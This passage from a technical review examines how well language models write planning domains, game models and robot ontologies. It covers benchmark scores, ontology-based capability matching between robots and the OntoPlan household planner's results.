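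Their best method produced domains in which a planner solved 95.19% of the problems, but they warn that these solutions may not work in the reference domain. Interpretability was consistently higher than feasibility, which suggests that the generated domains were too permissive. If an action lacks a precondition, such as a charged battery, correct plans still run in the generated domain, but some plans made in that domain fail in the reference domain.

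A change that makes more problems solvable can also make the domain less faithful. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reason step by step, the solving rate improved by about 16%, but feasibility and interpretability were slightly lower than with a plain prompt. Adding relevant examples improved both.

Running a plan tests only the actions it uses, so errors in the domain's other actions go unnoticed.

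### When several descriptions are reasonable

People can describe the same situation correctly in different ways, for example by treating a stack of plates as one thing or by listing every plate. A comparison with a single reference would count at least one of these descriptions as wrong. Researchers have several ways to reduce this problem:

- They can accept a family of answers. For "make a tower of height 3", Zuo and colleagues accept any choice of blocks.
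- They can have an expert read every output that fails to match, as Balyo and colleagues did. This is accurate but slow.
- They can compare behavior, either with plans or with *bisimulation*, a test of whether each model can reproduce every step of the other with the same probabilities.
- They can label features instead of writing a full reference. People read only the scenario and mark each feature as one that a description must include, may include or must not include.

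The last method seems the most suitable for open-ended scenes because it penalizes omissions and inventions without prescribing one structure, but someone still has to do the labeling. Evidence from Rosa and colleagues suggests that a language model is a poor substitute. They checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had rejected eight of the 17 faithful problems and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones.

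### A test with 44 scenarios

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) sets a much more open task than Planetarium. A model was given a description in ordinary English and had to choose the states and actions as well as the facts. It had to write them as a *partially observable stochastic game*, which specifies the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state and what each player observes. The output had to be JSON or Python code in a prescribed form.

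The 44 scenarios include ten toy environments, which Djaffal and colleagues used to test their scoring on models written by hand. The language models' task was to describe nine games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations with conflicting interests or scarce resources, and 14 cases in which the right action depends on local customs. The study reports 410 first outputs, before any repair, from five models:

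| Scenarios | Outputs | Passed the mechanical audit | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 135 | 134 | 0.366 |
| Situations | 135 | 104 | 0.432 |
| Cultural cases | 140 | 125 | 0.553 |

The audit tests whether the output runs, whether its probabilities add up to 1 and whether its states and actions fit together. F1 measures how closely the output's structure matches a reference. Djaffal and colleagues wrote a complete reference model for each game. For the other scenarios they compared lists of features, so those F1 scores are not comparable with the games' score.

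To compare two models of a game, their program pairs up the players, states and actions, whatever their names, and follows both games for three moves. Let m(g, r) be the amount of structure that the generated model g and the reference r have in common. Then

coverage = m(g, r) / m(r, r)
precision = m(g, r) / m(g, g)
F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Coverage here is the share of the reference that the output reproduces, not the share of an ontology's terms that the output uses. Suppose the reference has 10 units of structure and the output has 30, of which 8 match. Coverage is then 8/10 = 0.80, precision is 8/30 = 0.27 and F1 is 0.40.

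### Invented structure in the games

Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. The other 106 scored about 0.20 on average, so the perfect scores raise the mean considerably.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.556 | 0.488 | 0.498 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.531 | 0.453 | 0.472 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.432 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 6 of 27 |
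| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.313 | 0.142 | 0.171 | 1 of 27 |

Precision is lower than coverage for every model, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the models mostly add structure. But by the same scores, the models also missed 44% to 69% of the reference structure.

The clearest case of invention is a bidding game with two bid levels. Claude Opus 5 gave it four levels, from 0 to 3, although the scoring rules for this game explicitly forbid invented amounts. With two bidders, four levels allow 16 pairs of bids instead of four. Claude's world model grew to 101 states and had an F1 of 0.04. It passed the audit because a game with four bid levels is consistent, but a planner using it would look for the best strategy for that game instead of the one described.

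The size of the gap depends heavily on the method of comparison. With a looser method that compares lists of features, Claude's mean F1 on the games rose from 0.17 to 0.52, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.50 to 0.79. The most common difference from the reference was the number of end states, which differed in 99 of the 107 outputs that did not match. This can be a serious error, but it can also be a matter of taste, because one person may write a single "game over" state where another writes a separate state for each winner. The number of faithful models is therefore at least 28, the number of exact matches, and probably higher.

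Agreement with the references varied more between games than between language models. Average F1 was 0.634 for one game and 0.095 for another. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that the low-scoring games allow several reasonable descriptions. The references for those games could also be unusual, and only a review by people who did not write them could settle this.

### Different answers to the same request

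Djaffal and colleagues sent every game to every model three times, with identical prompts and the temperature set to 0, which should remove most randomness. F1 still varied across the three runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.168 over the 45 pairs of model and game. All three outputs matched the reference in only four pairs.

In 15 pairs, the model's three outputs were equivalent to one another, and in 11 of these they differed from the reference. A majority vote, which Dussard and colleagues use for robot parts, would not correct such errors. Vaccarino and colleagues found much the same for planning problems, where choosing among three samples raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.7%, and a perfect choice would have reached only 71.9%.

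### Omissions in open-ended situations

In the situations, most language models left out expected content rather than adding too much. Four of the five had a precision of 0.77–0.86 but a coverage of only 0.21–0.38. Claude Opus 5 again wrote the fullest world models, with a coverage of 0.72 and a precision of 0.45.

Some omissions made a valid model almost useless for planning. Djaffal and colleagues compared 11 valid situation models each from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one player had a choice between actions in all of Claude's models but in only one of GPT's, so a planner would have nothing to decide in the other ten. The mechanical audit did not detect this problem, and all 27 of GPT-5.6 Sol's scored situation outputs passed it.

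### The effect of naming a country

Djaffal and colleagues presented the cultural cases with and without the name of the country. When the prompt named the country, scores on an automated checklist of expected content changed by at most 0.019, while structural F1 fell by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.021 for Claude. Structural F1 rose by 0.010 for Llama, but a different provider ran Llama in each condition.

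Djaffal and colleagues also report a small drop for DeepSeek, which should be disregarded. According to a note in the paper, DeepSeek was run only with the country named, and its score without the country was estimated from the other models. That note is hard to reconcile with the total of 410 outputs, which includes 14 from DeepSeek without a country.

In one case, a robot in a human resources department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the label was "Crowded India", Llama produced a process with eight states, in which the robot could go from analyzing evidence to punishing the manager in two steps. When the label was "USA (Native American)", the process had 16 states. Chance could explain the apparent bias in this or any other single pair, because Djaffal and colleagues took only one sample for each condition, at a temperature of 0.7, and identical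 requests produce different structures even at temperature 0. The average fall for Qwen is harder to attribute to chance, but it also needs to be checked with repeated runs.

### How far to trust these numbers

The benchmark is small and made by hand, and Djaffal and colleagues present their results only as descriptions of these scenarios. Their scoring also penalizes legitimate differences in level of detail, to which they attribute the hand-written models' scores of only 0.68 to 0.78 in three of the ten toy environments. A score of 0.7 therefore does not prove that a model contains an error, although a score of 0.04 for a game with invented bids clearly reflects one.

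They designed a human review with the must-include and must-not-include labels described above, but have not yet carried it out. The automated checklist they used instead passed all 135 game outputs, including the one that failed the mechanical audit, so passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. They also did not run a planner on the outputs, so nobody knows how many of the structural differences would have changed a plan.

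The models in this study had to follow a schema, not a domain ontology. For example, the schema required a list of actions but did not specify which actions exist. Valid outputs can also misdescribe a situation under an ontology, because a consistent ontology still permits many false descriptions. However, the figure of 28 in 134 does not apply to ontologies, since one made for these games might have prevented some of the errors.

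### Which errors would a fixed vocabulary remove?

A fixed vocabulary helps most when a model would otherwise invent its own predicates. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had models write whole planning domains and found that the models sometimes created two predicates for one condition. One domain contained both *tile-clear* and *tile-free*, which a planner treats as unrelated. If painting a tile deletes *tile-clear* but moving onto it requires *tile-free*, the planner will let robots drive over wet paint.

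Duplicate predicates can also make a task impossible. Another domain had *tray_at_kitchen* for a tray in the kitchen and *tray_at* for a tray in any location. If one action records the tray's position with *tray_at_kitchen* and the next requires *tray_at*, the planner cannot apply the second action.

Liu and colleagues check each new action for such duplicates and have the model reuse existing predicates. Without this step, which also corrects syntax, the average share of test problems solved fell from 0.95 to 0.87 with DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 0.93 to 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. Huang and colleagues similarly update a list of predicates as the model writes. An ontology would supply such a list from the start, identical in every run.

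A generated domain can contain nearly all the right preconditions and effects and still leave many problems unsolved. The domains that Liu and colleagues generated contained 97–99% of the reference's preconditions and effects on average. But in Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 109 of them, planners solved only 47% of the problems with one model's domains and 33% with the other's. In a domain of that size, GPT-5-mini's coverage of 92–93% leaves about eight preconditions or effects missing, and one missing effect can block a plan.

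| Error | Example | Would a fixed vocabulary remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two terms for one condition | *tile-clear* and *tile-free* | yes, if the vocabulary itself has no duplicates |
| Terms from another version of the domain | object types in Planetarium | yes |
| Arguments in the wrong order | the start and end of a walk swapped | only if the two belong to different classes |
| Invented options | extra bid levels | only if it lists every permitted option |
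| Different levels of detail | one end state or several | partly, if it prescribes the level |
| Omissions | a missing road, or players without choices | no |

The results from Djaffal and colleagues suggest that shared names alone would achieve little in their games. Their program paired up states and actions regardless of names, so models lost no points for calling the same action "bid" or "offer", and using the same words would not have raised their scores. To raise them, an ontology would have to restrict the content, for example by declaring that the only bids are *low* and *high*. A constrained decoder could then block any other amount, but someone would first have to know that this game allows only those two bids.

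## Does a shared ontology make outputs portable between robots?

A shared ontology makes outputs only partly portable. It lets a second robot's software read and query a description, but the robot also needs its own working skills to act on it. In RoboEarth, a European project of the early 2010s, two different robots served a drink by following the same task description, which people had written by hand. Literature searches found no study in which two kinds of robot executed one description that a language model had written in an ontology's terms. The closest study used a fixed list of commands instead of an ontology.

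### One instruction, two kinds of hand

Suppose a model writes `act1 type PickUp` and `act1 actsOn cup1`, and a developer sends these triples to two robots. One has a gripper with two fingers, and the other has a suction cup. The exchange can fail at four levels:

| Level | What has to match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable format | Both programs can parse the notation. | The suction robot's software reads JSON, but the triples are in Turtle. |
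| Common terms | Both programs use the same names. | The suction robot has a command called *Grasp* and none called *PickUp*. |
| Common meaning | The names stand for the same things. | For the gripper robot, PickUp ends with the cup in the air. For the suction robot, it ends when the seal holds, with the cup still on the shelf. |
| Executable action | Each robot can actually do it. | The gripper lifts the cup, but the cup's curved side breaks the suction robot's seal. |

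A mismatch in meaning is the hardest to notice, because neither program reports an error. If the next action moves the cup to the table, the suction robot drags it along the shelf. An ontology can help by defining what must be true after a PickUp, but a programmer still has to make each robot's command meet that definition.

Whether a robot can carry out an action depends on the object as well as the robot. A suction cup easily lifts a smooth plate lying flat on a table, while a gripper may not be able to get a finger under the rim. A label such as "can pick things up" is therefore too coarse for either robot.

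*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that remains when a model or its data moves to a new body. Plans and meanings often carry over, it finds, but someone still has to connect them to the robot's skills, match commands to its controller, and deal with contact and recovery. Even the same instruction to move the hand forward by a given distance can make one robot press harder than another. The survey sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains. None fell under safety and recovery, which Domae and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is neglected rather than solved.

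### What RoboEarth demonstrated

The RoboEarth database held maps, object models and *action recipes*, which are descriptions of tasks. All of them used an ontology that extended KnowRob's. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*, explain how the system decided whether a robot could use a recipe. Each recipe lists the components and capabilities it needs, and each robot has a model of its own parts and software. An action a is feasible on a robot r if

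required(a) ⊆ available(r),

where a more specific item also counts. For example, if a recipe needs an EnvironmentMap, a 2DLaserScannerMap will do, because the ontology lists it as a subclass. The hierarchy also saves work for the people who write recipes. They state once that Reaching needs a movable arm, and every subclass of Reaching inherits the requirement.

In the experiment, a PR2 and a robot called Amigo worked in two hospital rooms that were new to them. Each had to open a cabinet, take out a drink and hand it to a patient in bed. The first robot did not know how the cabinet door moved, so it estimated the hinge's position and type while opening the door, then uploaded the result as part of the cabinet's model. The second robot found the same type of cabinet in its room and used the model to open the door. It needed the model to do this because its arm was not compliant, meaning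 that the arm could not yield to the door's motion.

This is good evidence for portability, because one robot acquired the knowledge and a robot with a different body used it. The transfer worked because the model described the cabinet rather than the first robot's arm movements.

People built the ontology, which had about 130 classes of action, and described the robots. *RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025) reports that experts also wrote the original recipes in a dedicated editor. Each robot needed its own programs for the basic actions, and a recipe could not teach it a motion it had no program for. Tenorth and colleagues assumed that all robots shared a base ontology. They reported no success rates because they considered a quantitative evaluation of such a system hardly possible, and they noted that matching capabilities cannot guarantee success.

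The matching is only as precise as the capability terms. In the OntoBOT case study, Martorana and colleagues mention that the HSR robot has both a gripper and a vacuum pad, but the capabilities they compare include only a general Grasping. A query would treat a robot with either tool as able to grasp the cup. They also left pouring out of HSR's capabilities because they knew of no report that it could pour, so the query treats HSR as unable to pour just because evidence is missing. Finer terms would make the answers more accurate, but people would have to test and record many more combinations of tool and object.

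### Can a model write the recipes?

Bozcuoğlu and Liu fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter CodeLLaMa on 350 recipes. Some came from RoboEarth, and GPT-4 wrote others, which the researchers checked. The model also received a description of the robot's surroundings. If a recipe contained a class or object that was not in the knowledge graph, queries about it failed and the system prompted the model again. Out of 100 attempts per request, 97 recipes were usable for looking at the objects on a table, 88 for "serve me a drink", 76 for "serve me the red small fruit" and 73 for clearing the table.

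A recipe can be "usable" in the sense that another robot recognizes its terms and still be wrong. The printed recipe for serving a drink puts a mug in the class DrinkingBottle and a table in the class Bed-PieceOfFurniture. RoboEarth's original recipe served a bottle to a patient in bed, so the model probably copied the classes from its training data. Another robot would recognize every term in this recipe, but it might look for a bed. The recipe for cleaning the dining table also uses only valid terms, but it has the robot put every object on the table in the trash, which few people would want. Bozcuoğlu and Liu used one simulated robot and did not test whether a second one could follow the recipes.

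### From a URDF file to an ontology

Capability matching also needs an accurate description of each robot, and writing one by hand is slow. URDF2Ontology, which Dussard and colleagues presented in November 2026, produces the description from a URDF file. The software and a language model go through these steps:

1. **Simplify the file.** The software keeps the links (rigid parts), the joints and their names, and drops shapes and masses.
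2. **Extract the parts.** The model looks at the links at the ends of the robot's structure and selects those that belong to sensors. It then finds where each sensor is attached. For the camera on the PR2's right forearm, it selects a link called *r_forearm_cam_optical_frame*, follows the structure upward and identifies *r_forearm_roll_link* as the mount. The link between them belongs to the camera.
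3. **Choose a class, one level at a time.** The model first sees only the broadest classes. After it has chosen VisionSensor, it sees only the subclasses of VisionSensor, such as Camera.
4. **Vote.** The software repeats each question and keeps the majority answer.
5. **Group the parts.** Two fingers and a tool frame (a reference point for positioning the tool) share a mount on the PR2's palm, so the model groups them and classifies the whole as a TwoFingerGripper.
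6. **Write the facts.** The model names the gripper and its parts, and the software adds them to the ABox with relations such as *hasSubPart*.
7. **Remove the part and repeat.** With the sensors gone, the grippers are at the ends of the structure. The process then continues with whatever moves the robot around, and finally with the arms, head and torso.

In the last pass, the model first identifies a chain of links as an Arm, then divides it into shoulder, upper arm, elbow, forearm and wrist. A link in the middle of an arm often has an obscure name, and it is easier to classify once the model has identified the arm it belongs to.

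### How errors get past the vote

Choosing from a short list at each level keeps every class within the ontology, which secures common terms. But the model cannot see the deeper classes when it makes an early choice, and later choices cannot undo it. If the model picks correctly at level k with probability qₖ, given correct choices so far, it reaches the right class with probability

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_d

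for a hierarchy with d levels. At 95% per level, four levels give 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

*Extracting Semantics*, the June 2026 forerunner of URDF2Ontology, reports this kind of error. It covered the sensors and hands of three robots. On TIAGo, the model classified the gripper's tool frame as a ToolHousing, although the frame is only a reference point and not a physical object. Once the model had entered the wrong branch, it could no longer choose the right class.

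Voting corrects random errors but can make systematic ones worse. Suppose there are two possible answers and five independent votes. If each vote is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because a misleading name favors the wrong answer, the majority is right 32% of the time. In practice, votes from one model on the same misleading name are hardly independent, so voting may achieve less than this calculation suggests.

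The earlier system also classified a button on the chest of Pepper, a humanoid robot, as a Bumper, a sensor that detects collisions. A program using this description could register a button press as a collision. The researchers suggest a rule that bumpers belong on the robot's base, which would expose the error. This is a sensible use of an ontology because the rule compares two facts that the model supplied separately, the part's type and its location.

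### Five robots

Dussard and colleagues tested URDF2Ontology with gpt-oss-20b on a laptop and an ontology they had designed themselves:

| Robot | Links in the file | Individuals in the result | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo (four legs) | 13 | 5 | found all four legs but did not divide them into segments |
| RB-VOGUI+ (wheels and an arm) | 53 | 34 | merged an arm that the file splits into two branches |
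| PR2 (wheels and two arms) | 82 | 61 | put both laser scanners in LaserRangeFinder, not Lidar |
| iCub (humanoid) | 134 | 84 | worked only without the robot's 150 touch-sensitive skin cells |
| Ingenuity (Mars helicopter) | 13 | 9 | classified the base as a QuadrupedalBase |

Ingenuity's four landing legs each have a rotating joint, so the model labeled them articulated legs and the whole assembly a four-legged base. Dussard and colleagues count this as a correct account of the helicopter's shape. But the ontology treats a QuadrupedalBase as a means of locomotion, and the stated purpose of these descriptions is to help choose robots for tasks. A program that needs a walking robot could therefore select Ingenuity, which cannot walk. The simplified file shows that the joints rotate but not whether a motor drives them, so the model could not determine whether the legs were powered.

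The PR2's laser scanners show a milder problem. Their names contained only the word "laser", and the model classified them as LaserRangeFinder even though the ontology also had a Lidar class. Unless the ontology connects the two classes, a search for robots with a Lidar will miss the PR2.

No reasoner checked the results, so a part could belong to two mutually exclusive classes without anyone noticing. Dussard and colleagues plan to add this check. It might not catch the error with Ingenuity's base, because a flying robot can also have working legs and a good ontology should allow for that.

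The evaluation counts the parts the system extracted but doesn't score them against a reference, so the system's accuracy is unknown. Dussard and colleagues describe the method as suitable for any ontology but tried only one. They also acknowledge that it fails when links have names like *link_01*, much as the models in the Pixar kitchen failed on objects with meaningless names.

### A robot cell with and without a schema

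Factories have a similar problem with their equipment. In *RODEOS*, Stäbler, Sohlbach and colleagues cite an estimate that custom data mappings add six to eight weeks to the setup of each robot cell (a robot's workstation and the equipment around it). They developed RODEOS, a shared vocabulary for such equipment, with a consortium of 24 organizations. It has a general core and separate modules for subjects such as skills and risks.

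A model of the GPT-4o class described one robot cell twice in JSON. The cell has a robot with a pneumatic gripper, a color camera and a program that detects defects. With the prompt alone, the model invented a field for image resolution, omitted a required contact point and used both *modelType* and *typeOfModel* for the same property. When the prompt also contained the RODEOS schema, the output had no fields from outside the schema, and all its internal references worked.

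As with OntoMetric, part of this improvement was inevitable because only one prompt listed the required fields. Using two names for one property is a more informative error, since it would cause problems under any schema. The comparison covers a single cell and has no scores, and no robot used either description. It supports the claim that a schema produces common terms, but it doesn't test any level of portability beyond common terms and a readable format.

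### When two robots use different ontologies

If two robots use different ontologies, someone has to align them by stating which terms correspond. In the work of Dussard's team, for example, two ontologies from the same laboratory use different terms for the PR2's hand. It is a ParallelGripper in the ontology for URDF2Ontology's predecessor and a TwoFingerGripper in the one for URDF2Ontology.

There are at least two plausible ways to connect these terms:

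| Statement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The two classes are the same. | A gripper whose two fingers swing shut like scissors becomes a ParallelGripper, which is false. |
| Every ParallelGripper is a TwoFingerGripper. | Searches for a TwoFingerGripper find both kinds. Searches for a ParallelGripper still miss hands that have only the broader label. |

The second statement is safer but less useful. A reasoner would reject the first only if one of the ontologies contained an axiom that contradicted it, such as "scissor-like grippers are never parallel."

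Automatic methods match ontologies by looking for similar terms. *Similarity recognition for OWL-based action recipes in RoboEarth* (2013) discusses methods that compare the entities of two ontologies in pairs, including some adapted from biological sequence comparison. The number of pairs makes this error-prone. Two ontologies with 130 action classes each have 130 × 130 = 16,900 pairs, and at most 130 of these are correct if no class has more than one counterpart. A program that wrongly accepted 1% of the other pairs would propose about 168 false matches. Allowing each class only one match would remove many of these, but it would also exclude correct matches when one ontology has a single PickUp class and the other has separate classes for gripping and suction.

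Terms with similar names can also differ in meaning. A program that compares names would match the two versions of PickUp in the first table, but one ends with the cup in the air and the other with the cup on the shelf. To find the difference, a program has to compare what each action requires and changes, and many ontologies do not record this. A practical safeguard is to have both robots perform the matched action on a few objects and check that the results agree.

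A shared base ontology reduces the alignment needed but does not eliminate it. Two teams can both start from DUL and agree on what an event is, then add different gripper classes that still need to be aligned.

### One plan on two robots

*Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Pixtral, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, on 10,000 simulated examples. The fine-tuned model writes a behavior tree from a photograph, an instruction and a list of available commands. The commands include MovePose, CloseGripper and tests such as whether the robot is holding an object. The list is a fixed vocabulary but not an ontology, because it has no class hierarchy or logical rules.

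The same trees ran on two robot arms, a Franka Panda with seven joints and a UR5e with six. The trees refer to places by labels such as the position of the yellow block, and separate software on each robot works out how to move its joints. Adami and colleagues report no failures on requests like those in the training data, but they do not give the number of trials. The two arms worked in identical setups and used the same gripper commands, so the experiment tests portability between arms more than between grippers.

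They then tested a different type of hand on paper. The training examples contained only grippers, but the list of commands in this test described a suction system, with new terms such as EngageVacuum. Asked to stack one cylinder on another, the model used the new terms correctly as words but switched on the vacuum while the arm was still in its home position, where the suction cup touches nothing and cannot form a seal. The model had adopted the common terms but had not learned what they mean in use. A rule that EngageVacuum requires contact would have let a planner or validator reject this tree. Adami and colleagues instead propose training on several kinds of hand.

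Newer studies test a different kind of portability by running one model on several robots. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a model put away chess pieces on four robots through a common interface, and each robot used its own geometry to turn the model's target positions into joint movements. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) used Gemini 3.7 Flash with three simulated arms that had the same gripper, changing only the software for sensing and control. *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) tested its model on a four-legged robot with an arm and on an HSR, both of which also had grippers. In these systems, the model can respond to each robot's situation during the task, so a single finished description does not have to work on every robot.

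*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) finds that when models write robot programs, the knowledge about a particular body is mostly outside the model, for example in the robot's basic commands and the checks on what may run. This fits the results from RoboEarth and from Adami and colleagues, where each robot had its own software for the basic actions. One could directly test what an ontology adds by sending the same model-written graphs to a robot with a gripper and one with a suction cup, once with the ontology and once with only a list of commands, and counting the failures at each level.

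## Does an ontology make robot planning more reliable?

Robot plans become much more reliable when a planner works out the actions and ordinary code supplies the facts about the scene. Researchers have not yet shown that the ontology itself adds much reliability. In October 2026, a system called OntoPlan succeeded on 89% of 150 household tasks, but a version with the ontology and no planner succeeded on 31%.

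### What a fair test would compare

An ontology-based robot system usually has several other parts that could make it more reliable, such as a planner, a searchable store of facts, handwritten action rules and a loop that retries after errors. To measure what the ontology contributes, a researcher would run every task with and without it, keeping the language model, the planner and the number of attempts the same. The version without the ontology should still have the same facts, for example in a plain table. Otherwise the test would measure the value of having the facts.

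The score should be task success, meaning the robot did what the instruction asked without breaking any condition along the way. If the robot solves b of the n tasks only with the ontology and c only without it, the ontology's effect on the success rate is (b − c)/n.

*AutoOntologyBench* comes closest to this design. It has nearly 20,000 tasks in seven domains, one of which consists of simulated household tasks such as putting a jar of honey in a cabinet. The agents have the same tools for carrying out a task whether they work with retrieved text, an ontology or both. These are the average success rates of nine recent models:

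| What the agent had | Household tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task itself | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| Retrieved text | 61.6% | 38.7% |
| An ontology it built | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| Retrieved text and an ontology it built | 60.5% | 44.8% |
| The experts' own rules | 64.7% | 57.8% |

Adding an ontology to retrieved text raised success by 6.1 points overall. On household tasks, it lowered success by 1.1 points, a difference small enough to be noise. The gain was largest in chemistry (11.9 points), where many tasks combine databases that use different identifiers for the same compound. A household task in one simulator has no such mismatch. An ontology might therefore help more when a robot has to combine a shop's product catalog with its own object names, but the benchmark has no robot task of that kind.

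These results are only weak evidence about shared ontologies. The agents built a new ontology for every task, and in a sample of 200 runs the median ontology had three classes. The experts' rules are closer to something several robots could share, and they beat retrieved text by 3.1 points on household tasks. But the benchmark derives its correct answers from those same rules, so this figure is an upper limit on their advantage.

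Mistakes in an ontology can also cause failures. On a subset of the benchmark's tasks, the researchers installed the experts' rules and then corrupted one element. The success rate fell from 79.1% to 55.5% on tasks that depended on that element and changed by only 0.6 points on the others.

### How OntoPlan works

OntoPlan keeps the scene in a store of facts, and its ontology and PDDL files share the same names. Nam and colleagues divide the work between a language model and two tools, one that searches the scene and one that runs the planner. Suppose the user asks the robot to cook the chicken from the refrigerator in the oven and then serve it on the kitchen's island table:

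1. The model decides whether the request is clear enough or needs a follow-up question.
2. It searches the stored scene for the chicken, the oven and the table, and can limit each search to a room or a floor. It never receives the whole scene.
3. It writes conditions in the ontology's terms. At the end, the chicken must be on the table. At some point before that, it must be inside the oven while the oven is closed and switched on.
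4. It arranges these conditions into an ordered list of subgoals.
5. For each subgoal, code builds a PDDL problem from the stored facts, and a planner called Fast Downward finds the actions.
6. The software updates the stored facts with the effects of those actions and moves on to the next subgoal.

Without the condition about the oven, the planner could carry the raw chicken straight to the table, because that also achieves the final state.

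Fast Downward doesn't support conditions that must hold throughout a plan, such as keeping the home office door closed, so OntoPlan uses a violation flag. In simplified form:

```
Open(door)
  preconditions:  robot at door; door closed
  effects:        door open
                  if door is office_door: violated

goal:             every other door open; not violated
```

No action can make the flag false again. If φ is the condition and the plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, then

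φ holds in every state ⇔ φ holds in s₀ and the flag is false in s_T.

An ordinary planner can therefore enforce a rule about the whole plan by checking one extra fact in the final state. The method works only if the model wrote the right condition in the third step.

### Results in five buildings

Nam and colleagues took five buildings from an existing dataset and made three versions of each. The small versions contain 50 to 121 objects and the large ones 954 to 1,269. They wrote ten tasks for each version and compared OntoPlan with two earlier methods, SayPlan and DELTA. All three methods used GPT-4o and the same 16 basic actions. In SayPlan, the model searches a map of rooms and objects and then writes the actions itself. In DELTA, the model writes PDDL files and a planner solves them.

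| System | Returned a plan | Plan ran to the end | Task success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoPlan | 99% | 99% | 89% | 18,100 |
| SayPlan | 66% | 39% | 27% | 216,000 |
| DELTA | 44% | 17% | 13% | 100,600 |

All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned ran to the end in a symbolic simulation, where a program checks each action's preconditions and applies its listed effects. This result was almost certain in advance because the simulation used the same action rules as the planner. The test could expose software bugs but not physical failures, such as a real gripper dropping a cup.

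DELTA is the more useful comparison because it started from the same action rules and used the same planner with the same settings. It returned no plan for 84 tasks. In 61 of these, the model's files mentioned undeclared objects, usually rooms, doors or stairs. In another 18, the files lacked facts about the initial state that the planner needed. Code that copies facts from a store avoids errors like these.

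SayPlan's missing plans have less to do with ontologies. In 44 of 51 cases, the model gave an invalid search command, most often by trying to expand an object as if it were a room.

### What happened without the planner

Nam and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of OntoPlan:

| Version | Task success | Tokens per task in large scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89% | 19,700 |
| Whole scene in the prompt, no queries | 87% | 72,700 |
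| Model writes the actions, no planner | 31% | 26,900 |

Replacing the queries with a text description of the whole scene hardly changed the success rate. Of the 150 tasks, the full system solved 13 that the whole-scene version failed, and failed 10 that the whole-scene version solved. The full system's success rate was therefore 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 9. In large scenes, both versions succeeded on 84% of tasks. The queries mainly save tokens, especially in large scenes. From small to large scenes, token use quadrupled with the whole scene in the prompt but rose by 15% with queries.

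Removing the planner had a far larger effect. The full system solved 87 tasks that the version without the planner failed, while the reverse happened on only one task. But that version used a single call to GPT-4o in place of the planner, so it also lost the ordered subgoals, the state updates between them and the chance to replan after an error. Nam and colleagues warn that the drop reflects the loss of the whole planning process, not just the search or the match between the ontology and PDDL.

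Neither reduced version removed the ontology. Without the planner, the model still had the scene queries, the ontology's terms and the PDDL action rules. The baselines can fill some of the gap:

| | Facts in an ontology-based store | Scene supplied only as text |
|---|---|---|
| Planner finds the actions | OntoPlan, 89% | DELTA, 13% |
| Model writes the actions | OntoPlan without the planner, 31% | SayPlan, 27% |

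This comparison is rough because the four systems also differ in other ways. When the model wrote the actions, the version with the ontology did only slightly better than SayPlan. DELTA's planner didn't help because the model kept giving it faulty files, and DELTA did worse than SayPlan. Success was high only when a planner received complete facts with matching names.

An ontology can supply such facts, but an ordinary database with the same names presumably could too. OntoPlan's reasoner saves some programming by tracking where carried objects are, but a programmer could write that rule in ordinary code. No experiment has compared OntoPlan with a version that has the same planner and facts but no ontology.

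### The failures that remained

OntoPlan failed 17 of the 150 tasks. In 13 of these failures, it picked the wrong object or place. For example, it chose the wrong dining table, and it took "the study" to be a bedroom although the building had a home office. In two more, the model left out part of the goal.

In another case, the user asked the robot to reach the kitchen through the living room because someone was cleaning the corridor. The model did not write a condition about the corridor, so the planner had no flag to keep it from using the corridor. In the last case, the model produced no valid goal.

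Sixteen of the 17 failures therefore ended in a plan that ran without errors but did the wrong thing, much like the valid but unfaithful planning problems that models write from text. The ontology could not have been used to tell which dining table the user meant, because both tables belong to the same class. It could help only if it recorded a feature the user had mentioned.

Asking the user can resolve ambiguous instructions. Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan on ten deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as a request to bring "the book I was reading yesterday." It reached the goal in eight cases when a person answered its questions, and in one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions.

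OntoPlan was also given ten impossible requests, and it responded to nine of them by asking a question. The other request was to turn on a book, and OntoPlan planned to turn on a lamp instead. That plan was valid because a lamp can be on or off. With ten requests of each kind, these results are only suggestive. The baselines also had no way to ask questions.

### Would a newer model still need the planner?

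GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have become much better at planning since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models complete PDDL descriptions of 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with a validation program:

| Solver | Tasks solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
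| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
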